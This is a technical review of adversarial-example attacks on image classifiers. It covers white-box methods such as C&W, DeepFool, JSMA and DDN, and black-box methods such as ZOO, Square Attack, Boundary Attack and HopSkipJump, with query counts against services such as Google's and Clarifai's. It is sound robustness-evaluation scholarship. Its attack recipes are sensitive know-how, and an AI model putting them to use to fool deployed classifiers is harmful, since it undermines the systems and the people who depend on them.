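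Aiming each run of Auto-PGD at a different wrong class can work better than starting each run from a different random point. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts on the ordinary DLR loss with nine runs on the targeted version. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points, but random restarts usually did better on MNIST. Nine runs take 1.8 times as much computation as five, so part of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

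Another of their results suggests that budget is not the main reason. Qin and co-authors had tested their CIFAR-10 defence with a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, and reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%. Nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD, with 900 steps in total, gave 52.85%.

Developers of defences sometimes cite such a plateau as evidence that their test was strong enough. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports only a marginal drop in robust accuracy between 100 and 1,000 steps of PGD, and treats the lack of effect from restarts as a sign that the defence doesn't mask gradients. This inference is unsafe. On the Atzmon model, all six versions of PGD with cross-entropy, with five restarts each, gave a robust accuracy of 78.94%, which overstated the true figure by more than 38 points. A plateau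 shows that continuing the same attack with the same loss would find few more adversarial examples. To learn whether others exist, a tester needs a different loss or a different kind of attack.

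## Why do L-BFGS, JSMA and C&amp;W cost more, and are they still worth it?

L-BFGS, JSMA, DeepFool and C&W are minimum-norm attacks, and most of them need far more computation per image than PGD. For L-BFGS and C&W, much of the extra computation comes from the repeated search for the penalty constant c. Newer attacks avoid the constant and often find equally small changes in 100 to 1,000 steps, although researchers have often treated the extra computation as necessary for accuracy. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, describes attacks that follow the model's sensitivity to each pixel as generally faster and easier to use in training, but often less precise than attacks that solve an optimisation problem.

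### L-BFGS: a penalty with an unknown weight

Szegedy and co-authors described the first attack on deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image x and a target label t, they wanted the smallest δ that gives x + δ the label t. Computing it exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum instead:

> minimise c · ‖δ‖₂ + L(θ, x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

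L is the loss for the target label, so it falls as the model becomes more confident in t. The attack is named after its optimiser, limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and uses it to choose each step.

The constant c sets how heavily the objective penalises a larger change. The attack solves the problem for one value of c, checks the label, adjusts c and solves again. Szegedy and co-authors write that they look for the minimum c that works, but because c multiplies the size of the change here, the closest example should come from the largest c that still produces the target label. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss generally isn't.

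L-BFGS found very small changes to the input, with an average distortion as low as 0.062 according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). But Goodfellow and colleagues noted that its optimisation needed too much computation to be practical for adversarial training at the time.

### JSMA: choosing pixels in pairs

Papernot and co-authors (2016) designed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) for the ℓ0 norm, so it changes few pixels but changes each one as far as possible. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. As Carlini and Wagner describe the attack, it uses these derivatives to compute two numbers for each pair of input values:

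- α is the combined effect of the pair on the target's logit.
- β is the combined effect of the pair on all the other logits, added together.

The attack picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with positive α and negative β. It changes those two pixels, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains, the loop ends when the model gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

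Pairs help because a single pixel may not meet both conditions. Suppose raising pixel p adds 3 to the target's logit but also adds 1 to the others, while raising pixel q takes 1 from the target and 4 from the others. Neither qualifies alone, but together they give α = 2 and β = −3. The drawback is that n input values form n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| Dataset | Input values | Pairs to score at each step |
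|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 4.7 million |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 pixels | 268,203 | 36 billion |

Carlini and Wagner estimate that JSMA's pair search would take 2³⁶ operations per step on ImageNet, or about 69 billion, which matches counting each pair in both orders. They could not run the full attack, and its success fell sharply when they removed the pair search, so they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image.

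Counting forward and backward passes would miss nearly all of this computation. The two numbers can be computed from just the gradient of the target's logit and the gradient of the sum of all logits, so two backward passes per step are enough for an image of any size.

JSMA also selects pixels poorly because it treats every logit as equally important. It rejects a pixel that adds 10 to the target's logit and 15 to the least likely class's logit, even though the least likely class may have almost no effect on the prediction. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) added more flexible variants, including an untargeted one.

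### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest flat boundary

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2016), treats the model as linear around the current image. If the right class's logit exceeds class i's by m, and g is the gradient of that difference, the approximate ℓ2 distance to the boundary between the two classes is m / ‖g‖₂. Suppose the right class leads "cat" by 2 with a gradient of length 4, and leads "dog" by 3 with a gradient of length 10. The distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so DeepFool steps towards "dog", although "cat" has the higher logit. It then recomputes the gradients at the new point and repeats the process until the label changes.

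DeepFool has no constant to search for, and Rony and colleagues counted an average of only 25 gradient computations per image on CIFAR-10. But it stops at the first error it finds, without then moving closer to the original image, so how small a change it finds depends on how nearly linear the model is. With changes of up to 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, an undefended CIFAR-10 network still classified 38.3% of images correctly under DeepFool, compared with 0.2% under C&W.

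### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum of L-BFGS but tested alternatives for each part of it. Their ℓ2 attack solves

> minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Here c multiplies the error term, so a larger c puts more weight on fooling the model and less on staying close. The function f has to be zero or negative exactly when the model gives the target label. They compared seven candidates on MNIST and chose the difference between logits:

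> f(x′) = max( highest logit other than t − logit of t, −κ )

The parameter κ (kappa) controls how confidently the model must misclassify the example. f keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds the highest other logit by κ, so κ = 0 requires only a tie, while κ = 20 requires a lead of 20. High-confidence examples are more likely to fool a second model that the attacker has never seen, and Carlini and Wagner recommend them for testing whether attacks transfer between models.

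For random target classes, the logit difference gave an average distance of 3.47, and cross-entropy gave 4.35, about a quarter more. Both succeeded every time. Three other candidate objectives, which used the softmax probabilities, succeeded on 44% to 55% of attempts.

A one-pixel example shows how the loss and the constant interact. Let a change of δ reduce the right logit's lead to 1 − 2δ, so that the label changes at δ = 0.5. The table gives the δ that minimises δ² plus c times each loss:

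| c | Cross-entropy | Logit difference, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 (fails) | 0.25 (fails) |
| 0.5 | 0.30 (fails) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.36 | 0.50 |

Cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence in the new label grows, so only one value of c gives the smallest perturbation. With the logit difference, any c of at least 0.5 gives it.

The choice of c matters more in real networks, because a large c makes the first steps move towards a misclassification and ignore distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a form of binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance at the best possible c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

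The attack keeps pixels valid with a change of variables. It optimises w instead of δ and sets

> x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives pixels between 0 and 1. This avoids ordinary clipping, which can disrupt optimisers that use momentum. Using tanh mattered little in practice, since plain gradient descent with clipping after each step gave an average distance of 3.41.

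Carlini and Wagner optimise w with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step for each variable using averages of its past gradients. Two simpler optimisers found equally good examples but took longer. The attack can also start from several random points near the image. It then rounds pixels to the 256 levels of a real image file. The changes are so small that rounding can undo them. If it does, a further search adjusts one pixel at a time.

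The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions repeat this kind of optimisation many times. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel whose change contributes least to the error, and repeats until the ℓ2 attack can no longer fool the model. The ℓ∞ attack penalises only the entries of δ above a threshold, which it lowers by 10% whenever all entries are below it. Both start with a tiny c and double it until the attack succeeds.

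### The 2016 comparison

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with JSMA, DeepFool, FGSM and BIM on undefended models. They left out L-BFGS, noting that DeepFool was already known to find closer adversarial examples than L-BFGS. The table gives average distances, with success rates below 100% in brackets. The ℓ2 rows use the easiest wrong class because DeepFool can't target a specific class. The other rows use random target classes.

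| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | C&W | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| ℓ0 | JSMA, using logits | 56 | 58 | failed |
| ℓ2 | C&W | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| ℓ∞ | C&W | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| ℓ∞ | BIM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| ℓ∞ | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The C&W attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and about 10 times slower than BIM. Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact times because only some of the implementations ran in parallel on a graphics card.

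C&W's extra computation helped much less in ℓ∞ than in ℓ0. BIM even found adversarial examples slightly closer to the original images than C&W did on CIFAR-10 when both targeted the easiest class, with an average distance of about 0.008 compared with 0.009.

C&W's fivefold lead over DeepFool on CIFAR-10 also shrank in a later test. Carlini and Wagner had written their own version of DeepFool. Rony and colleagues used a different implementation on a network of the same design and measured 0.180 for DeepFool and 0.154 for C&W. On ImageNet, DeepFool averaged 0.380, lower than C&W's 0.469, though its average excludes the few images on which it failed. Old comparisons like this depend heavily on how well the researchers implemented the rival attack.

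### How C&W broke defensive distillation

C&W became well known for defeating defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and co-authors that is now mainly of historical interest. The developer trains a network whose softmax divides the logits by a temperature T, such as 100, then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's output probabilities. The developer then sets T = 1 when using the second network. Papernot and co-authors had reported that the defence cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%.

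During training, the second network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, to compensate for their division by the temperature. Carlini and Wagner measured the average sum of absolute logits at 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. When the temperature returns to 1, the gradients of the softmax round to zero, which stops L-BFGS, DeepFool, FGSM and the version of JSMA that uses softmax outputs.

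All three C&W attacks succeeded on every image. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 distance to a random target only from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

This result is mostly due to the loss function, although it is sometimes taken as proof that robustness tests need computationally intensive attacks. L-BFGS stopped failing on distilled networks once Carlini and Wagner gave it their logit-based loss. They had already broken the defence with a standard attack in a shorter paper that year, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). After they scaled down the inputs to the softmax and made two other minor changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. FGSM still failed after rescaling, for reasons they could not explain.

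### Is the loss itself slow?

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, tested the losses separately from the rest of each attack. They ran simple gradient steps on an ImageNet network, using the cross-entropy gradient (as in L-BFGS), its sign (as in BIM) or the difference between two logits (as in C&W), and produced 1,000 targeted examples with each. In one experiment they multiplied every gradient by the same number, and in the other they rescaled each step so that the absolute pixel changes added up to the same total.

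| Update | Iterations, same multiplier | Iterations, same total change | Time for 250 iterations, same total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 | 5.6 s |
| Sign of cross-entropy | 80 | 116 | 5.6 s |
| Logit difference | 126 | 95 | 5.8 s |

The C&W loss took only about 4% more time per iteration than the fastest alternative. Ozbulak and colleagues concluded that C&W is slow mainly because of its extensive search rather than its loss.

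They also call the sign update the worst of the methods when the total change is equal, but this ranking depends on the norm. They add up the absolute changes, which is the ℓ1 norm, and updates that concentrate on a few sensitive pixels do better under that measure. The sign update spreads the change evenly, which suits an ℓ∞ budget, and it produced much smaller ℓ∞ changes in their experiments.

Cross-entropy needed the fewest iterations here, although it did worse than the logit difference in the C&W experiments. One likely reason is that these runs had no size penalty, so they needed no constant to balance the loss against it. Carlini and Wagner attributed cross-entropy's poor results to its gradient, which averaged 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search would then be far too large by the end. However, Ozbulak and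 colleagues show that the gradient of targeted cross-entropy stays strong while the model assigns high probability to another class. It fades only once the model assigns high probability to the target, which limits how high the attack can push that probability.

### Adjusting the budget during a single run

Each iteration of DDN, the attack with which Rony and colleagues avoid the constant, has four parts:

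1. Compute the cross-entropy gradient and rescale it to a fixed length, which falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run.
2. Add this step to δ.
3. Reduce the permitted distance by 5% if the current image already fools the model, and increase it by 5% otherwise.
4. Rescale δ to exactly that distance, then clip and round the pixels.

The attack returns the closest adversarial example it has seen. It rescales the gradient, so the gradient's size doesn't matter unless it is exactly zero. The attack changes the distance by 5% per step so that 100 steps can shrink it from 1 to about 0.006 (0.95¹⁰⁰), which is roughly the smallest change an image file can record, one pixel by one level out of 255. Near the boundary, one increase and one decrease multiply the distance by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the search closes in gradually.

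DDN works only in ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) extended the idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms with an attack called FMN. Until FMN finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the gradient, much as DeepFool does. If the correct class's logit leads by 2 and the gradient of that lead has size 4, measured in the dual norm, FMN allows a further change of 0.5. After its first success, it shrinks or grows the allowed change by a percentage that falls over the run.

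FMN then takes a gradient step on the logit difference and projects δ back only if it exceeds the budget. DDN always rescales δ to the full budget, which Pintor and colleagues found unsuitable for sparse changes. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings, starts with an unlimited budget so that the search is unrestricted in its first steps.

Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) approximates the boundary as flat, like DeepFool, but it continues after the first error and moves along the boundary towards the point closest to the original image. Pintor and colleagues note that such attacks converge in relatively few steps, but each step requires solving a fairly computationally intensive optimisation problem.

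### σ-zero: making a count differentiable

Gradient descent can't minimise the ℓ0 norm directly, because a count of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth approximation:

> ℓ0 is approximately the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

An entry of 0.5 counts as 0.996, an entry of 0.01 as 0.09, and an entry of zero as 0. The attack adds up these values and divides the sum by the number of inputs, which keeps it at or below 1. It then adds a loss that is at least 1 while the model is correct and zero once the model errs. This puts the two terms on a comparable scale without a constant to balance them. While the model is correct, the gradient of the loss moves the search towards an error. After that, only the count has a gradient, and the attack removes changes that aren't needed for the error.

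The approximation alone tends to leave tiny changes on every pixel, so after each step σ-zero sets changes smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly whenever the model misclassifies the current image, and falls slightly when it doesn't.

The next table shows results on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. EAD adds an ℓ1 penalty to C&W, and BB is a boundary attack, started here from an image the model already assigns to another class.

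| Attack | Median inputs changed | Passes per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 90 | 5,700 | 1.92 |
| FMN | 26 | 2,000 | 0.59 |
| BB | 16 | 2,010 | 4.68 |
| σ-zero | 11 | 2,000 | 0.73 |

EAD used the most passes and changed the most inputs, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because EAD minimises a different norm. BB took more than six times as long as σ-zero for nearly the same number of passes, because of the computation it does between passes. On an undefended ImageNet model, BB took 232 seconds and σ-zero took 1.2.

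### Does the extra computation find closer examples?

Rony and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They ran C&W both with its full search and with a limit of 100 steps. The table shows the mean ℓ2 distance of successful untargeted attacks. Every success rate was at least 99.4%.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, 4 constants × 25 steps | 1.738 | 0.192 | 1.581 |
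| C&W, 1 constant × 100 steps | 1.592 | 0.173 | 0.986 |
| C&W, 9 constants × 10,000 steps | 1.396 | 0.154 | 0.469 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 | 0.150 | 0.383 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 | 0.148 | 0.362 |

More computation helps C&W, more than halving the distance between its adversarial examples and the original images on ImageNet. But DDN found closer examples on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100 steps than C&W did with tens of thousands, and its distance on MNIST was within 5% of C&W's. The full C&W run on 1,000 ImageNet images took over 35 hours.

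The search for c explains much of this gap, since trying nine constants takes up to nine times as much computation. The runs are also long. Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 steps for completeness, although they found that Adam came within 5% of its best result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time. Even 1,000 steps is ten times what DDN needed. Rony and colleagues point out that penalty methods usually converge slowly, and the row with a single constant supports this. With the same 100 steps, and with settings tuned for each dataset, C&W still found larger changes than DDN.

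C&W still outperforms DDN on some models and tasks. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, its mean distance from the original image was 0.280, compared with 0.287 for 1,000 steps of DDN. On an undefended MNIST network with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, C&W lowered accuracy to 42.1% and DDN lowered it to 45.2%. Taking the closest result from C&W, DDN and DeepFool for each image lowered accuracy to 40.8%, so the attacks don't all fail on the same images.

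C&W is reasonable as an additional ℓ2 test when time allows, or for producing high-confidence errors by raising κ. There is little reason to use L-BFGS now, because C&W solves nearly the same problem with a better loss. JSMA is also hard to justify on images, because the C&W attack changed less than a third as many pixels and σ-zero needs neither a search over pixel pairs nor a constant.

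## What can an attacker do without gradients, and at what cost in queries?

FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W all need white-box access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, and the number of queries needed depends mostly on how much each output reveals. A score-based attack receives the probability of every class, while a decision-based attack receives only the predicted label. A transfer attack builds its adversarial examples using a different model and may not query the target at all. Most of the measurements below date from 2017 to 2020, so they are useful for comparing the methods but don't show what the best current attack can do.

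### ZOO: measuring the gradient one pixel value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, ran a version of the C&W attack without access to gradients. ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, estimates how the loss f changes with pixel value i from two queries:

> derivative ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h, with h = 0.0001

Here eᵢ is 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. C&W's loss is a difference between two logits. Remote services rarely return logits, so ZOO uses the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities instead. The two differences are equal because softmax divides every class's exponential by the same total, which cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from the other. The equality fails only when the software rounds a probability to zero.

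Estimating a full gradient takes two queries per pixel value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 for a 299 × 299 ImageNet image. A white-box attacker needs only two passes. ZOO therefore picks 128 pixel values at random in each iteration, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries and updates only those values.

On CIFAR-10, ZOO fooled the model on every image, with an average ℓ2 distance of 0.200 compared with 0.180 for C&W. On ImageNet, it searched for a 32 × 32 perturbation and enlarged it to full size, which reduced the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072. With 1,500 iterations per image, or about 384,000 queries, it succeeded on 88.9% of images at an average distance of 1.20, compared with 100% at 0.37 for C&W.

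Targeted attacks on ImageNet need far more queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues took a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and made the network label it a grand piano. This took 20,000 iterations, or about 5.1 million queries. The attack enlarged its search pattern twice during the run, and it failed without this enlargement.

### Square Attack: random patches at the limit of ε

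Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also uses the model's scores, but it relies on random search instead of estimating a gradient. At each step, it makes a random change to the input and queries the model once. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class shrinks, and discards it otherwise.

The attack's efficiency comes from its choice of proposals. In the ℓ∞ version, it covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour channel of each stripe to either +ε or −ε. It then picks a square at a random position and resets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε. Every pixel stays at the limit of the budget unless that would take it outside the valid range, so the search moves only between corners of the permitted box. The squares start at 5% of the image's area and halve in area eight times over 10,000 queries.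 On a 224 × 224 image, their sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3.

Square patches suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides a small square filter across the image. A patch can change a filter's output the most only if it covers the whole filter. For a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 patch completely covers 16 filter positions. A 4 × 9 patch has the same area but covers 14, and a 2 × 18 patch covers none.

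Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect of each design choice in Square Attack on a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, at ε = 0.05. Changing scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took 401 queries on average. Grouping the same number of pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using one sign per colour channel within each square reduced it to 73. Starting from uniformly random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91. All versions succeeded on every image.

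On VGG-16, another ImageNet network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images. However, the attack was allowed a large perturbation. An ε of 0.05 is about 13/255, well above the 8/255 common for CIFAR-10.

In the ℓ2 version, all pixels share one budget, so the attack can't push every pixel to a limit. Instead, it removes the change inside one random window and uses the freed budget in another. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, it failed on 0.7% of images against ResNet-50 and needed a median of 170 queries for the rest.

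### The Boundary Attack: starting from the wrong side

With labels alone, small changes to the original image teach an attacker nothing, because the label stays the same. Labels vary only near the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore started from an image that the model already gets wrong and moved it towards the original:

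1. Draw random noise until the model gives it a wrong label. For a targeted attack, start from a real image of the target class.
2. Take a random sideways step, adjusted so that the new image is as far from the original as before.
3. Take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model still gives a wrong label. Otherwise, return to the previous image and draw another direction.

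The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the sideways step, about half of the random directions should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the step is so large that the boundary curves within it, so the attack shortens the step. If around half or more do, the attack lengthens it. The attack also shortens the inward step when too few attempts succeed and lengthens it when too many do. The search has converged when the inward step approaches zero.

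Progress is slow because each accepted step removes only a small fraction of the remaining distance to the original input. If every accepted step shortened that distance by 1%, reducing it a hundredfold would take 459 accepted steps. Near the original, the inward steps have to be much smaller than 1%, and a rejected proposal provides no information except that the attack must return to its previous point.

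Brendel and colleagues counted passes on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 |
| C&W | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary Attack | 1,200,000 | 0 |

With this effort, the Boundary Attack found changes about a third smaller than C&W's on the same network and about 15% larger than DeepFool's. On MNIST, its changes were about 28% larger than C&W's. These ratios come from median squared distances, so they don't match the averages in the original C&W comparison.

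The table contradicts the rating of the Boundary Attack as less computationally complex than C&W, which Brunner and colleagues repeat from a review by Zhao and co-authors. Its complexity could be lower only if the attacker stops early. The distance to the original image falls fastest at the start, and after about 10,000 queries a targeted example looked like the original tiger cat to a person, while the model still classified it as a dalmatian.

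The method needs only the name a model returns, so Brendel and colleagues could also use it to fool two commercial Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities. Some of the changes to the images were as small as those on ImageNet networks, but most were considerably larger, and a few left slightly visible noise.

### HopSkipJump: a gradient direction from yes-or-no answers

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, observed that the Boundary Attack wastes its rejected proposals. A direction that leads back to the correct label shows where the boundary is just as well as one that doesn't. Their attack takes a point on the boundary and queries many nearby points around it. It then averages the directions, counting each one as positive if the label there is wrong and negative if it is right:

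> estimate = average of φᵦ · uᵦ, where φᵦ = +1 if the label at x + r·uᵦ is wrong and −1 if it is right

Here x is the boundary point, each uᵦ is a random direction of length 1, and r is a small radius.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the wrong labels lie to the right of a vertical boundary, so the true direction is (1, 0). The attack tries the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The model gets the first two wrong and the last two right. Reversing the last two makes all four point right, so averaging them largely cancels their vertical components and gives (0.7, −0.1), which is about 8 degrees from the true direction.

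The estimate is much rougher for real images, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, 100 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image give an estimate about 82 degrees from the true direction, only slightly better than the 90 degrees expected from a random guess. With 1,000 directions, the angle is about 66 degrees. A rough estimate still helps, but its inaccuracy is the basic reason label-only attacks need thousands of queries.

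Each iteration starts with a binary search between the current misclassified image and the original to find a point close to the decision boundary. The attack then estimates the gradient direction at that point, using 100 queries in the first iteration and more in later ones. Finally, it moves along the estimate, halving the step until the model gives a wrong label, and the next binary search brings the image back towards the original. For ℓ∞ attacks, it steps along the sign of the estimate, as FGSM does with the true gradient.

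The next table shows the median ℓ2 distance of untargeted attacks after a fixed number of queries. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models are ResNets.

| Dataset | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
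| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples closer to the original images with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. In ℓ∞, about 70% of HopSkipJump's examples were within 8/255 of the original after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to reach that rate. Targeted attacks were again much harder. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's targeted examples were still a median distance of 10.95 from the original images after 20,000 queries.

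Chen, Jordan and Wainwright also report that targeted HopSkipJump matches C&W on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. The comparison is loose because they compare their own median distance on a ResNet with an average distance of 0.33 for C&W.

### GeoDA and later label-only attacks

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) estimates the direction in nearly the same way as HopSkipJump. It then returns to the original image and moves along that direction until the label changes, whereas HopSkipJump steps onwards from the boundary point. If the boundary were flat and the estimate exact, this would give the closest adversarial example in one iteration. Real boundaries curve slightly, so GeoDA repeats the procedure from the new boundary point.

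Rough estimates do less harm early on, when there is still a lot of distance to remove, so GeoDA saves most of its queries for later. Rahmati and colleagues derived the best schedule mathematically. With their settings, each iteration uses about 41% more queries than the one before. GeoDA can also restrict its random directions to smooth, low-frequency patterns, which leaves fewer dimensions to estimate. They tested it on 350 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and report these median ℓ2 distances:

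| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Iterations in 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 | 800 |
| HopSkipJump | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 | 42 |
| GeoDA | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 | 14 |
| GeoDA, smooth patterns | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 | 14 |

GeoDA reaches the smallest distance at every query budget, and smooth patterns help most when queries are scarce. But HopSkipJump's distance after 20,000 queries is more than twice the 0.84 that the original HopSkipJump paper reports for a network of the same design. A distance of 0.84 would have beaten GeoDA. The two measurements used different images, so the ranking at 20,000 queries is uncertain.

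A more recent attack, *ADBA* (2024), saves queries by comparing directions without locating the decision boundary precisely. It tests two directions at the same distance, and if only one fools the model, the boundary is closer in that direction. This outcome is most likely when each direction has an even chance of fooling the model, so ADBA tests at the median distance to the boundary. In the paper's experiments, it significantly outperformed four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

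An attacker who can see a model's scores needs far fewer queries than one who sees only its labels. On ResNet-50, the median distance for HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, fell below 5 between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Square Attack, which uses scores, fooled the model on half of the images within that distance in about 170 queries. The experiments used different images, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of roughly 6 to 30 times. A service that returns only labels therefore slows attacks but doesn't make them impossible.

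### Transfer attacks and the meaning of "gray-box"

A transfer attack needs a substitute, a second model that behaves similarly to the target. The attacker has full access to the substitute, runs an ordinary gradient attack on it, and sends the result to the target, hoping that both models make the same mistake.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the substitute-model attack with ZOO on CIFAR-10. They gave the substitute the same architecture as the target and trained it on 150 images and synthetic variations of them.

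| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the substitute | 76.1% | 11.5% | 0.005 seconds |
| C&W on the substitute | 25.3% | 5.3% | about 0.5 minutes |
| ZOO on the target | 100% | 96.8% | 3.4 to 4.0 minutes |

Training the substitute took another 7.8 minutes, but only once. FGSM transferred better than C&W here largely because it made much bigger changes, with an ε of 0.4, about 13 times the usual 8/255. The low success rates partly reflect the tiny training set, so they don't show the limits of the method. Brendel and colleagues cite earlier work in which examples built on several substitutes at once fooled the target up to 100% of the time in some settings. They also note that training the target on adversarial examples from an ensemble of other models worked well as a defence against transfer.

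Transfer also best illustrates a gray-box attack, in which the attacker has partial knowledge of the model. In the ZOO experiment, the attacker knew the target's architecture but not its parameters. Another attacker might know the training data or have an older version of the model. Partial knowledge can also reduce the number of queries. To attack ResNet-50, Rahmati and colleagues ran DeepFool on the smaller ResNet-34 and favoured random directions close to the one it found, which significantly improved GeoDA's estimates.

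C&W is a white-box attack and doesn't belong in this category, although the review by Zhao and co-authors puts it here. Chen, Zhang and colleagues classify it as white-box because its loss uses the logits, which are internal to the network, and because minimising that loss requires backward passes through the target. The mistake may come from C&W's frequent use in transfer attacks, but any gradient attack can be used on a substitute model. Specifying what the attacker has, whether gradients, scores, labels, training data or a similar model, helps avoid this confusion.

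### Why queries and time differ

A query takes less time than a gradient step because it needs no backward pass, but the large number of queries outweighs this saving. Even if a forward pass took only a third as long as a forward and backward pass together, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take 25 times as long as C&W's 16,000 steps.

Batching makes a larger difference. On CIFAR-10, ZOO's settings allow up to 2.3 million queries per image, 128 times the 18,000 passes that C&W's allow, but ZOO took only 17 times as long (3.43 minutes versus 0.20). ZOO's 256 queries per iteration don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can process them together. Most of HopSkipJump's queries also come in batches, and GeoDA's batches are even larger. In the Boundary Attack, each proposal starts from the outcome of the previous one, so the queries for a single image mostly have to run one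 at a time.

An attacker using an online service faces a different limit. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, attacking one image would take:

| Attack | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ℓ∞, average on ResNet-50 | 73 | 2.4 seconds |
| HopSkipJump, short run | 1,000 | 33 seconds |
| HopSkipJump or GeoDA, long run | 20,000 | 11 minutes |
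| ZOO, untargeted, ImageNet | 384,000 | 3.6 hours |
| Boundary Attack, until it converges | 1,200,000 | 11 hours |

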